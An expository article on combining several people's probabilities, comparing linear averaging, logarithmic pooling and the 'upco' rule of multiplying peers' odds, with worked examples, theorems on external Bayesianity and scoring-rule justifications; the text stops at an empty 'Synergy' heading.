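# Geometric Opinion Pooling and Multiplying Other People's Likelihood Ratios

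## Odds, likelihood ratios and the problem of combining opinions

Opinion pooling combines several people's probabilities for the same event into a single probability. It is needed when people disagree and somebody still has to report one figure or act on it. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, give the examples of a climate panel that must report to its government, a jury that must settle the facts of a case, and statisticians who hold different estimates for the same events. They say that the problem has no obvious solution once people disagree even mildly. Researchers have proposed and compared pooling rules since at least the 1960s, and Genest and Zidek (1986) published a critical survey of this work, *Combining Probability Distributions*, with a long annotated bibliography.

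Most of the rules either average the probabilities in some way or multiply them, and the two approaches can give very different answers from the same reports. In an invented example, three experts put the probability of an event at 10%, 10% and 20%. All three would have said 2% before seeing any evidence. The obvious way for a decision-maker to get one number from these reports is to take their mean, which is 13.3%.

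Whether 13.3% is a good answer depends on what the experts know in common. If all three read the same dossier and weighed it differently, 13.3% is a fair compromise. If each found something separate that pushed her up from 2%, there are three unrelated reasons to raise the figure, and 13.3% looks far too low. The 2% is the *starting probability* (the "prior" in textbooks), the probability people held before they took any of this evidence into account. *Shared evidence* is evidence that all the pooled people have already used, and *private evidence* is evidence that only one of them has used.

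### Odds and Bayes' rule

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A horse with odds of 7 to 5 of winning has a 7/12 chance. The probability of an event is its odds divided by one plus its odds.

Odds are useful here because they give Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, its simplest form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

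The likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates it with American deaths in 2000. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January died that year, so a randomly chosen American had a 0.87% probability of dying, or odds of about 0.0088. Suppose the person is 75 or older. People of that age made up 57% of those who died and about 5.6% of those who survived, so the likelihood ratio is about 10.1. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives odds of 0.089, or a probability of 8.2%.

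Taking the logarithm of the odds turns the multiplication into an addition. This saves work over many updates, but the more important reason for it, according to Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, is that it gives a better grip on the strength of evidence: a piece of evidence adds the same amount to the log odds wherever a person starts. The figures of the three-expert case look like this, with natural logarithms:

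| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1/49 ≈ 0.020 | −3.89 |
| 10% | 1/9 ≈ 0.111 | −2.20 |
| 20% | 1/4 = 0.25 | −1.39 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |

If an expert followed Bayes' rule in moving from 2% to 10%, she saw evidence with a likelihood ratio of 49/9, or about 5.4. For the expert who moved from 2% to 20%, the ratio is 49/4, or about 12.3. Each has seen fairly strong evidence for the event, even though both still consider it unlikely.

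### When likelihood ratios multiply

Evidence usually comes in several pieces, and it is tempting to multiply their likelihood ratios one after another. This is correct under *conditional independence*: once it is given whether the hypothesis is true, learning one piece of evidence tells nothing about another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* has the condition in its usual form, for two witnesses who both report that a claim A is true. With E₁ and E₂ for the reports, and P(X | Y) for the probability of X given Y, it reads:

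P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A)
P(E₂ | E₁, not-A) = P(E₂ | not-A)

In an invented example, the claim that John was at the scene of a crime starts with a probability of 50%. Two witnesses, Ruth and Sam, would each say "he was there" with probability 80% if he was and 20% if he was not, and neither knows what the other has said. Ruth's report that he was there has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the odds from 1 to 4 and the probability to 80%. Sam's report has the same ratio and raises the odds to 16 and the probability to 94%.

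Ruth's and Sam's reports are not independent outright. The probability that Sam will place John at the scene is 50% before Ruth gives her report and 68% after. It rises because her report makes John's presence more probable, which in turn makes Sam's report more probable. Two reports that are independent given the truth can also be independent outright only if at least one of them is worthless as evidence, so outright independence is the wrong thing to require of experts.

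Now suppose Sam only repeats what Ruth told him. Once Ruth has spoken, Sam will repeat what she said whether or not John was there, so his report adds a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 80%. Multiplying 4 by 4 would count Ruth's evidence twice and give 94%.

Both lines of the condition matter. Suppose that Ruth and Sam would speak independently if John was there, but that if he was not, they would have agreed on their story beforehand, and either both or neither would place him there. The probability that both place him there is then 64% if he was there and 20% if he was not. The likelihood ratio is 3.2 and the probability that he was there is 76%, which is lower than on Ruth's word alone, so Sam's agreement counts slightly against the claim.

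Philosophers have argued about whether agreement can create credibility out of nothing. C. I. Lewis wrote in 1946 that independent witnesses who tell the same story can make it highly probable even if each is rather unreliable, so long as each has some credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that they need none. Olsson proved in 2002 that Lewis was right if independence means conditional independence. In odds form the reason is short: a worthless report has a likelihood ratio of 1, and any number of ones multiply to 1. (Lewis's own notion of independence was weaker, and under it, oddly enough, BonJour's position is at least consistent.)

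### Representing a group and revising an opinion

Someone who has several people's probabilities may want an opinion that represents the group, which doesn't require anyone in the group to change their mind. Or they may want to revise their own opinion after hearing the others. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) calls the first task *aggregation* and the second *updating*. "Credence" is the philosophers' word for a degree of belief. *Taking Advantage of Difference in Opinion* (Bradley, 2007) also separates the two tasks. It observes that disagreement can stand in the way of a group decision, but that disagreement arising from different information also gives each member a chance to improve their own opinion.

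Aggregation and updating differ in what one may assume about evidence. Writers on aggregation often suppose that the members of a group have already met, explained their reasons and revised their probabilities until nobody wishes to revise further. By then they have presumably shared most of their private evidence. Updating happens earlier, when a person first hears a probability from someone whose reasons she may not know.

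They differ in their standards as well. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) imagine three epidemiologists who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be gone by 2030. One might want a single figure from them to brief a policymaker, check the group's track record, or decide whether the group is liable for a decision it took. Fairness to the members is a sensible aim if the figure has to represent them. The decision maker who hears 10%, 10% and 20% wants to know how probable the event is, and has no duty to be fair to the experts.

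The distinction between shared and private evidence is less clear than the definitions suggest. Easwaran and colleagues describe two people trained to tell male chicks from female ones, who look at the same chick and end up 70% and 90% confident that it is male. They may have responded to different cues, and neither can say which. It is hard to decide whether they share their evidence, and there may be no fact of the matter.

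### Treating other people's opinions as evidence

For updating, Bayesians have a complete answer in principle. Another person's opinion is a fact about the world, and one learns from it as from any other fact. If Q reports the probability q for A, the listener's new odds are

odds(A | Q reports q) = odds(A) × P(Q reports q | A) / P(Q reports q | not-A)

The ratio on the right reflects the listener's own view of Q. If she thinks Q reports 20% for everything, the ratio is 1 and she should keep her probability unchanged. If she thinks Q rarely reports a probability as high as 20% unless the event is going to happen, the ratio may be 50. Easwaran and colleagues regard conditioning on the report in this way as correct for anyone who has the necessary probabilities.

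The same idea can be used to combine opinions. An imagined decision maker hears all the members' opinions and conditions on them, and her conclusion stands for the group. Keeney and Raiffa named this the supra-Bayesian approach in 1976, though it goes back to earlier work by Winkler and Morris. Morris (1977), in *Combining Expert Judgments*, proved that for a single calibrated expert (one whose stated probabilities match how often things happen) judging a continuous quantity, the decision maker should multiply the expert's probabilities by her own. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, derived a product formula for experts whom the decision maker takes to be conditionally independent given the event and given its complement. They also found that Bayes' theorem leads to a linear average of her probability and the experts' when she specifies only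 the mean of the reports she expects and requires her formula to meet a consistency condition. The weights in this average need not lie between zero and one, so the result is only a partial defence of ordinary averaging.

Hardly anyone can condition on opinions in practice. Easwaran and colleagues count the probabilities this would require. With two yes-or-no propositions there are four basic possibilities. If a single peer may spread her probability over them in steps of 25 percentage points, she can do so in 35 ways, and the listener needs a probability for each of 4 × 35 = 140 combinations. With two peers and steps of 10 points, there are over 300,000 combinations. Even the three-expert case, with its single yes-or-no event, has over two million if the experts may report any whole percentage.

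The listener's harder problem is knowing what numbers to put in the table, since a computer could store all two million of them. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of meeting a professor from a distant university and having no prior opinion about what she is likely to believe. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, point out that this situation is common. A patient hears what the doctor thinks is causing the symptoms but not the test data and background knowledge behind it, and may never have formed any view about how probable that diagnosis was under each possible illness. Dietrich and List raise a further difficulty for groups, whose members would have to agree on the whole table.

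Pooling rules are shortcuts that avoid using this table. At least for updating, it seems right to judge them by whether they come close to the result that a person with reasonable views about the experts would get by conditioning.

### The linear pool

Linear pooling, the oldest and most familiar shortcut, takes a weighted arithmetic average of the probabilities, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. Equal weights give 13.3% for the three experts. Putting half the weight on the expert who said 20% and a quarter on each of the others gives 15%. Since an average always lies within the range of the reports, no weights can produce a figure above 20%.

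That is a serious limitation if the experts hold private evidence. Dietrich and List imagine climate experts who all start from a much lower probability for an event and then, each for private reasons, raise it to 90%. The group now knows more than any one member, so its probability should be above 90%, but a linear pool stays at 90%. Pettigrew and Weisberg give an example in which averaging loses certainty. Two people start with the same probabilities for two tosses of a coin: 1/3 for two heads, 1/3 for two tails, and 1/6 for each mixed order. One sees the first toss land heads, and the other sees the second land tails. Between them they know that the result was heads then tails, yet the average of their revised probabilities gives that sequence only 1/3, and gives 1/3 each to two sequences that one of them has ruled out.

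Under linear pooling, the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities people gave to that event, and not on how they divided the rest among the alternatives. Aczél and Wagner in 1980, and McConway in 1981, proved that with more than two basic possibilities, linear pools are the only rules that have this property and also keep any opinion the whole group holds. A panel can therefore take its questions one at a time, and the group's probability of snow won't change if someone adds a question about hail. However, linear pooling does not commute with updating. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, two people regard two coin tosses as independent; one gives heads a probability of 1/3 on each toss and the other gives it 2/3. If both learn that the first toss landed heads and then average, heads on the second toss gets 1/2. If they average first and then update the average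 on the same news, it gets 5/9. The result can also depend on order when someone averages with one person at a time. Someone at 30% who meets a peer at 50% and then one at 80% ends at 60%, but the opposite order takes her to 52.5%.

Raiffa showed in 1968 that the mismatch with updating disappears if, when news arrives, each person's weight is scaled by how probable they had thought the news. In the coin example, one person had thought heads twice as probable as the other had, so the equal weights become 2/3 and 1/3, and the average of the updated opinions is again 5/9. Elkin and Pettigrew find this natural, since the person who expected what happened deserves some extra trust. Madansky proved in 1964 that, with fixed weights, the only linear pools that always commute with updating are those that give one person all the weight. This requirement, called *external Bayesianity*, is the main argument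 for averaging log odds instead.

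## Logarithmic pooling and external Bayesianity

Logarithmic pooling takes a geometric average of people's probabilities, where linear pooling takes an arithmetic one. It starts from a partition, a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. Each of n people gives a probability to every possibility on the list. For each possibility x, one raises every person's probability to the power of that person's weight, and multiplies:

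pooled P(x) = c × P₁(x)^w₁ × P₂(x)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ

The weights are nonnegative and sum to one. Unless everyone agrees, the geometric averages add up to less than one, and the constant c scales them up to sum to one. The probability of any broader event is then the sum over the possibilities it contains, so it can depend on how finely the list divides those possibilities.

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, pools two example forecasts of tomorrow's weather. One forecaster assigns probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4% to sunny, cloudy and rainy, and the other assigns 75%, 5% and 20%. As odds these are 15:9:1 and 15:1:4. With equal weights, the geometric averages are 15:3:2, or 75%, 15% and 10%.

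For a yes-or-no question the formula reduces to a weighted mean of log odds:

ln(pooled odds) = w₁ × ln(odds₁) + … + wₙ × ln(oddsₙ)

The experts who say 10%, 10% and 20% have log odds of −2.20, −2.20 and −1.39. The mean is −1.93, which corresponds to odds of 0.146 and a probability of 12.7%. If the expert who says 20% gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, the pooled odds are 1/6 and the probability is 14.3%.

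These figures are close to the 13.3% and 15% that linear pooling gives, because the three reports are close to each other. The two rules differ more when the reports are further apart. Neyman also imagines a meteorologist whose three weather models put the chance of a direct hurricane hit on Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. The arithmetic mean is 35% and the logarithmic pool is 30.7%. On a yes-or-no question, both pools stay within the range of the reports.

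### Updating before or after pooling

Albert Madansky proposed external Bayesianity and proved that linear pools with fixed weights generally fail it. His RAND memorandum, *Externally Bayesian Groups*, introduces it as an axiom of group rationality, requiring that a group's decisions look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian.

Suppose all the members receive the same news, and let L(x) be the probability of that news if x is the true possibility. The members may disagree about how probable each x is, but they must agree on L. A member who follows Bayes' rule multiplies her probability for each x by L(x) and rescales. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if pooling the updated opinions always gives the same result as updating the pooled opinion with L.

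Logarithmic pooling passes, and the proof takes one line. Write kᵢ for the constant that rescales member i's updated probabilities. Before the final rescaling, the pool of the updated opinions is

[k₁P₁(x)L(x)]^w₁ × … × [kₙPₙ(x)L(x)]^wₙ = K × P₁(x)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ × L(x)^(w₁ + … + wₙ)

The constant K collects the kᵢ. It is the same for every x, so the final rescaling removes it. The weights sum to one, so the last factor is L(x). This leaves the pool of the original opinions multiplied by L(x), which is how one updates the pool.

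In the proof, the sum of the weights matters only for that last factor. If the three experts each had a weight of one, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would multiply the pooled odds by 64.

The table shows what happens to the three experts' reports when news with a likelihood ratio of 4 arrives.

| | Reports | Arithmetic mean | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 10%, 10%, 20% | 13.3% | 12.7% |
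| Update, then pool | 30.8%, 30.8%, 50% | 37.2% | 36.8% |
| Pool, then update | (none) | 38.1% | 36.8% |

The weights don't have to sum to one when news only rules possibilities out. *A theory of Bayesian groups* (Dietrich, 2019) distinguishes news that corresponds to a set of the group's possibilities from news that doesn't. If those possibilities describe only the weather, "it will not rain" rules some of them out, while a radio forecast of rain only makes some more probable than others. When news only rules possibilities out, L(x) is always 0 or 1, and raising it to any positive power leaves it unchanged, so weights with any positive sum will work. Most evidence is more like the radio forecast, and for that the weights must sum to one.

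External Bayesianity is desirable for practical reasons. If the order of pooling and updating matters, someone can gain by choosing when to disclose a fact. Raiffa showed in 1968 how members could try to increase their influence by insisting that the group compute its opinion before an experiment's result came in. *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs* (Faria and Smith, 1997) reports Genest's point that an externally Bayesian group need not meet again once the data have arrived, since anyone can update the agreed opinion. Dietrich also mentions the argument that a group that fails to update by Bayes' rule is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that it would accept individually but that together guarantee it a loss.

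External Bayesianity applies only when the members agree on the strength of the evidence. If one expert thinks the evidence multiplies the odds by 90 and another thinks it multiplies them by 5, the logarithmic pool multiplies its odds by the weighted geometric mean of the two factors.

"The same news" also has to mean the same likelihood ratio, not the same final opinion. Wagner (2010) makes this precise for Jeffrey conditioning, in which an experience changes the probabilities of some events without making any of them certain. He proves that, for discrete distributions, a pooling method is externally Bayesian if and only if it commutes with Jeffrey conditioning described by ratios of new to old odds. Describing the experience by the new probabilities does not work, because if three people start at different odds and all move to 70%, the experience has had a different strength for each of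 them.

### What the theorems prove

Logarithmic pooling is externally Bayesian, while linear pooling is not. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, showed that under certain regularity conditions the logarithmic pool, with nonnegative weights that sum to one, is the only externally Bayesian pooling formula. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, described the externally Bayesian formulas in general.

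The conditions do a lot of the work. Genest's theorem concerns a continuous quantity, such as next year's rainfall. Faria and Smith explain that it also assumes that the pooled density at a point depends, apart from rescaling, only on the densities the experts give to that same point, and that the dependence is the same at every point. They call the first part of this assumption strong and rather arbitrary. If the dependence may differ from point to point, and the possibilities divide into at least four sets that nobody can neglect, the general form is

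pooled P(x) = c × g(x) × P₁(x)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ

where g is a fixed positive function. The weights still have to sum to one, but some of them may be negative. One can get rid of g by also requiring that the pool keep any opinion that everybody holds: if all the experts hold P, the formula gives something proportional to g(x)P(x), and this equals P only if g is constant.

Many more rules are externally Bayesian if one drops the assumption that each point is pooled separately. Dietrich and List point out that the weights may then depend on the reports, as long as two sets of reports get the same weights whenever updating on the same evidence could turn one into the other.

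The median is externally Bayesian on yes-or-no questions. It gives all the weight to the person in the middle, who stays there after common news because the news multiplies everybody's odds by the same factor. For example, the median of 10%, 10% and 20% is 10%, and after news with a likelihood ratio of 4 it is 30.8%, which is what updating 10% gives. More generally, the weights on a yes-or-no question may depend on the gaps between people's log odds, because common news doesn't change these gaps. A pool can therefore give less weight to an outlier and still be externally Bayesian.

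Other ways of letting the reports set the weights do violate external Bayesianity. *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling* (Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2023) discusses choosing the weights that make the pool as spread out as possible. For the three experts, this puts all the weight on the 20% report because it is closest to 50%. If news then arrives with a likelihood ratio of 16, the updated reports are 64%, 64% and 80%. The method now gives 64%, whereas updating the earlier pool of 20% gives 80%.

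Dietrich and List conclude that no fully compelling set of axioms yet singles out the logarithmic pool with fixed weights, since the extra axioms in the known proofs are technical. Dietrich's later paper comes closer. He lets L(x) be zero, so that news can rule possibilities out as well as make them more or less probable, which the older work did not allow. He adds two mild axioms: if everyone finds all possibilities equally likely, so does the group, and small changes in the reports never cause a jump in the pool. Logarithmic pools with fixed weights that sum to one are then the only rules left, provided that there are more than two possibilities and at least one that nobody rules out. Roughly, when news rules possibilities out, different reports can become identical, and this links weights that could otherwise vary.

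Papers sometimes omit these conditions. Carvalho and colleagues, for instance, describe logarithmic pooling as the only externally Bayesian rule. The uniqueness results don't apply to a single yes-or-no question, which is the case most people care about. There, someone who rejects linear pooling because it fails Madansky's test still has to choose between the mean of the log odds, their median, and a mean that leaves out the highest and lowest.

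### An average of the experts' evidence

Another argument for averaging log odds comes from Bayes' rule. If the experts start with the same probability and each updates by Bayes' rule, each expert's log odds equal the starting log odds plus the logarithm of her likelihood ratio. The average is therefore the starting log odds plus the average of the log likelihood ratios. Neyman describes the pool as the opinion of a hypothetical expert who received evidence of average strength.

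The likelihood ratios in the three-expert case are 5.4, 5.4 and 12.3, and their geometric mean is 7.1. Multiplying the starting odds of 1/49 by 7.1 gives odds of 0.146, which is again a probability of 12.7%.

If all three experts read the same dossier, this amounts to averaging their judgments of its strength, as one might average three measurements of a table. If they have seen different things, Neyman notes, it seems more natural to add their evidence than to average it. His example is a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts start at 50% that tomorrow's flip will land heads, and each moves to 2/3 after seeing one flip land heads. Together, they should be at 2/3 if they saw the same flip and at 3/4 if they saw separate flips. Logarithmic pooling gives 2/3 in both cases because its inputs don't include which flips the experts saw.

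### The logarithmic score and Kullback-Leibler divergence

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score based on the probabilities she reported and what happened. It is proper if she maximises her expected score by reporting what she believes. Under the logarithmic rule, her score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. Someone who says 10% scores −2.30 if the event happens and −0.11 if it doesn't.

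In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) connect every proper scoring rule to a way of pooling. For a yes-or-no question, a forecast's score if the event happens differs from its score if it doesn't. The pooled forecast is the one for which this difference equals the average of the forecasters' differences. Under the logarithmic score, the difference is the log odds, ln p − ln(1 − p), so the result is logarithmic pooling. Brier's quadratic score, the other common choice, leads to linear pooling because the difference is linear in the probability.

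The connection between logarithmic pooling and the logarithmic score can be justified by imagining a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject. A client will pay her by the logarithmic score, and she hires experts, promising each the same kind of payment multiplied by that expert's weight. To maximize her guaranteed profit, she should report the logarithmic pool of the experts' forecasts. If outcome x occurs, she receives the logarithm of c × P₁(x)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ, where c makes the pooled probabilities sum to 1, and pays out w₁ ln P₁(x) + … + wₙ ln Pₙ(x). Her profit is therefore ln c for every outcome, which is positive unless the experts agree. Any other report would give at least one outcome a lower probability than the pool does, and she would earn less if that outcome occurred.

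With the three experts weighted equally, reporting 12.7% earns her 0.0087 whether or not the event happens. Reporting the arithmetic mean, 13.3%, would earn her 0.057 if it happens and 0.0015 if it doesn't.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence gives a second version of the argument. For two probability distributions Q and P it is

D(Q‖P) = the sum over all x of Q(x) × ln(Q(x) / P(x))

and it equals the logarithmic score that a person should expect to lose by reporting P when Q is correct. It is zero only if the two are the same. Abbas showed in 2009 that the logarithmic pool is the distribution Q that minimises the weighted average of D(Q‖Pᵢ) over the experts. This follows from the definition, since the weighted average works out as D(Q‖pool) + ln c, which is smallest when Q is the pool. The minimum is ln c, the forecaster's guaranteed profit again. Neyman and Roughgarden, who extend the result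 to other proper scoring rules, read it as a kind of compromise: the pool is the opinion that, if it were correct, would make the experts least wrong on average.

These elegant results give little reason to prefer logarithmic pooling to linear pooling. Divergence is not symmetric, so the resulting pool depends on the order of its arguments. A general theorem of Banerjee and colleagues (2005), which Neyman quotes, implies that the linear pool is the Q that minimises the weighted average of D(Pᵢ‖Q). The profit argument also depends on a choice, that of the score the client uses, and Neyman and Roughgarden acknowledge that choosing a score is a value judgment. The logarithmic score treats reports of 1% and 0.1% as very different, while the quadratic score treats them as nearly the same. Someone with good reason to care about that difference has a reason to average log odds. Neither argument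 bears on whether the experts' evidence overlaps.

### Zeros, very small reports and unanimity

If an expert with positive weight gives a possibility a probability of zero, the pooled probability is zero, whatever the others think. Carvalho and colleagues note that an expert who is certain of one exact value makes the whole pool certain of it, however little weight she has. If every possibility is ruled out by some expert, as when one person says 0% and another says 100% on a yes-or-no question, the formula gives no answer. Most authors avoid this by admitting only reports without zeros.

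The veto is sometimes right. In the earlier example, two people each saw one of two coin tosses, and averaging their opinions gave the true sequence only 1/3. Under logarithmic pooling, each of them rules out the sequences she knows to be false, so the true sequence gets 100%. Dietrich defends the veto because a rational person who is fully certain presumably has conclusive evidence, and the group should adopt her certainty. He also proves that there is no good way to avoid it. A rule that satisfies his version of external Bayesianity and his two mild axioms, and that gives an answer even when the experts have jointly ruled everything out, must copy the opinion of one fixed member. But his defence depends on the certainty being justified. People do say "zero" when they mean "not worth thinking about", so whoever collects the reports ought to ask which they meant.

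Very small reports cause a milder form of the same trouble. Suppose that one of the experts who said 10% says 0.01% instead. The arithmetic mean of the three reports falls to 10.0%, and the logarithmic pool falls to 1.4%. Now let her say one in a million. The arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the logarithmic pool drops to 0.3%. Few people can tell a probability of one in ten thousand from one in a million by introspection, and here the difference changes the answer by a factor of more than four. (Reports very close to 100% have the same effect in the other direction.)

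Sometimes an extreme report should strongly affect the pool. In Neyman's example, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. Two experts have each looked under a different bed and seen nothing, so each gives that bed 0.04% and the other two 49.98% each. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed. The linear pool gives that bed 49.98%, while the logarithmic pool gives it 94.6%. A logarithmic pool can exceed every report when there are more than two possibilities. How to treat an extreme report depends on whether the expert has good evidence for it. If nobody knows, taking the median of the log odds is a reasonable protection against a careless extreme report.

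Logarithmic pooling also preserves unanimity. If all three experts say 10%, the pool is 10%, even if private evidence raised each expert's probability from 2%. Dietrich and List argue that external Bayesianity also loses its appeal when evidence is private, since it concerns evidence that everyone receives. If each expert receives a separate, conditionally independent item with a likelihood ratio of 4, the group's combined evidence has a ratio of 64, but the logarithmic pool's odds rise only by a factor of 4.

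### Should an expert who foresaw the news gain weight?

A well-known objection to fixed weights is that they ignore how well each expert predicted new evidence. If one expert thought a piece of news much more probable than another did, and the news then arrives, she seems to have shown better judgment and to deserve more weight from then on. But if her weight rises, updating and pooling no longer commute. Faria and Smith report a related complaint from Dennis Lindley, who in 1985 thought it perverse that a group should have to settle its weights in advance.

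An invented example shows how much updating the weights can matter. Anna gives an event a probability of 1% and Ben gives it 50%. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool is 9.1%. They then learn something that had a 90% probability if the event happens and a 1% probability if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 90. Anna had given this news a probability of 1.9% and Ben had given it 45.5%, 24 times as much. After updating, Anna is at 47.6% and Ben at 98.9%. If the weights stay equal, the pool is now 90.0%. If they are updated in proportion to the probability each person gave the news, Ben gets 96% of the weight and the pool is 98.7%.

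The best reply is that the second figure comes from counting the news twice. At 9.1%, the group's odds were 0.10. News with a likelihood ratio of 90 should raise them to 9.0, or 90.0%. To get from 9.1% to 98.7%, the group would have to treat the news as more than eight times as strong as it is. Ben expected the news because he thought the event probable. The news already supports that judgment by raising the odds of the event, so he shouldn't also get extra weight for it.

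The intuition that he should change the weights probably comes from linear pooling, where it is correct, as Raiffa's rule for rescaling the weights showed. With that rule, the arithmetic mean of Anna's and Ben's reports goes from 25.5% to 96.9% whether he pools or updates first. A linear pool needs the change in weights to reflect the full strength of the news. It behaves like the opinion of someone who thinks that one of the experts has the right model but doesn't know which, so news that one model predicted better should change how likely she thinks each model is to be right. A logarithmic pool updates by the whole likelihood ratio with its weights unchanged.

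This reply covers only the question that the news was about. Ben's success may well be a reason to trust him more on the next question, and a group should learn from its members' records. Faria and Smith's proposal lets the weights respond in this way and keeps a modified form of external Bayesianity. The members first agree on which variables depend on which. They then pool their opinions about each variable separately, given the variables it depends on. The weights for a later variable may depend on how an earlier one turned out. For example, a group forecasting the winter's temperature and then the demand for gas could give one member's opinion about demand more weight after learning that the winter was cold. The members must also agree on one another's expertise, and the evidence must not change which variables depend on which.

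A forecaster can learn the weights from the results of many separate questions. In Neyman and Roughgarden's method, she adjusts the weights slightly after each question, in the direction that would have improved her last score. Over T questions, her total shortfall relative to the best fixed weights grows no faster than the square root of T, so her average shortfall per question shrinks towards zero. Their theorem assumes a bounded score, but the logarithmic score is unbounded, since a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens receives an infinite penalty. Neyman's thesis therefore covers learning weights for logarithmic pooling in a separate chapter. Carvalho and colleagues instead put a probability distribution over the weights and update it as data arrive. They warn that the weights remain hard to identify for some combinations of opinions and data.

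## Upco and the multiplication of reported odds

On a yes-or-no question, logarithmic pooling averages the experts' evidence and so never leaves the range of their reports. Easwaran and colleagues propose a rule that adds the evidence up. They call it *upco*, short for "updating on the credences of others". If a person gives an event probability p and learns that a peer gives it q, she should move to

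new probability = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

Under Upco, an agent multiplies her own odds by her peer's. Easwaran and colleagues define a peer as someone she trusts to have formed an opinion responsibly, probably on evidence different from her own. Someone who is 60% sure that Montevideo is the capital of Uruguay has odds of 3/2. If she meets a friend who is also 60% sure, her odds rise to 9/4, a probability of about 69%.

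With more peers, she multiplies all the odds together. This is the logarithmic formula with a weight of one for everybody.

Over a partition, Upco multiplies everyone's probabilities for each possibility and rescales the products to sum to one. If one person gives three possibilities 50%, 30% and 20%, and another gives them 40%, 30% and 30%, the products are 0.20, 0.09 and 0.06, and the result is 57%, 26% and 17%. The first possibility rises to 57% even though neither person gave it more than 50%.

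Some reports are informative only at this level of detail. Suppose Carol thinks Bob's birthday is equally likely to be any of 365 days, and Alice tells her that it is either 8 April or 9 April, with equal probability. If Carol applies the two-way formula to the question "Is it 8 April?", Alice's 50% has odds of 1, so Carol's probability stays at 1/365. If she multiplies over all 365 days instead, she correctly reaches 50% for each of Alice's two dates.

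Multiplying over a partition also keeps some agreements that linear pooling destroys. The two people who regarded two coin tosses as independent, and gave heads 1/3 and 2/3, are an example. For each of the four sequences the product of their probabilities is 4/81, so upco gives each sequence 1/4 and the tosses remain independent. The arithmetic mean gives 5/18 to each sequence with two equal results and 4/18 to each mixed one, so that the tosses are slightly correlated, which neither person believed. (Logarithmic pooling also preserves the independence here, since it multiplies too.)

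The formula is much older than its name. Easwaran and colleagues trace it to George Boole, whose *On the Application of the Theory of Probabilities* (1857) discusses how to combine testimonies or judgments. Morris, Bordley and Dietrich later defended multiplicative rules that include upco for two people as a special case.

### The view of a peer that leads to upco

Upco gives the same result as Bayes' rule for a listener with certain simple expectations about her peer's reports. Suppose she knows that the peer rounds to the nearest ten percentage points, which leaves eleven possible reports. She thinks that, if the hypothesis is true, the chance of hearing a report is proportional to the report itself: 0 for "0%", 1/55 for "10%", 2/55 for "20%", and so on up to 10/55 for "100%". (The numbers from 0 to 10 add up to 55.) If the hypothesis is false, she expects the same chances in reverse order,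 from 10/55 for "0%" down to 0 for "100%".

If the peer reports 80%, the likelihood ratio is 8/55 divided by 2/55, which is 4, the same as the odds corresponding to 80%. In general, a report of q has a likelihood ratio of q/(1 − q), so conditioning on it multiplies the prior odds by the peer's odds. If the peer may report any number between 0 and 1, the corresponding densities are 2q if the hypothesis is true and 2(1 − q) if it is false.

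With several peers, the listener must also assume that their reports are conditionally independent of each other and of her own evidence. If a peer has used evidence she already has, the peer's report is weaker evidence for her than its odds suggest.

Many other views of the peer lead to the same formula, because only the ratio of the two densities matters. Easwaran and colleagues write them as

density of q if the hypothesis is true = c × q × h(q)
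density of q if the hypothesis is false = c × (1 − q) × h(q)

where c is a constant and the function h cancels from the ratio. It describes how prone the peer is to give each report. For a cautious peer who rarely strays far from 50%, h has a sharp peak there, and the listener can still use upco unchanged.

Easwaran and colleagues allow h to be any strictly positive function, which is slightly too broad. Both densities must integrate to one, and they can do so with the same constant c only if the reports, weighted by h, average exactly 50%. If h peaks at 10%, the two densities need different constants, which don't cancel in the likelihood ratio, so a report of 50% no longer counts as no evidence. The whole family can be described more simply as the views on which a listener who starts at 50% adopts whatever probability the peer reports.

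Easwaran and colleagues present Upco as a heuristic for people who have no such densities in mind. They claim that it gives reasonable results where densities roughly like these would be reasonable.

According to *Updating on the evidence of others*, Dietrich showed in 2010 that when opinions are about objective chances, upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. For example, if two experts each see Neyman's coin, whose chance of heads is unknown, land heads once, each has a density of 2x for the chance x. The product, rescaled, is 3x², which has a mean of 3/4, the right answer if they saw separate flips. If they instead multiply their odds for tomorrow's flip, 2 and 2, they get 80%, which is too high, so the result depends on which opinions they multiply. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, also find upco specially suited to matching the results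 of conditioning when the opinions concern hypotheses about chances.

### Synergy

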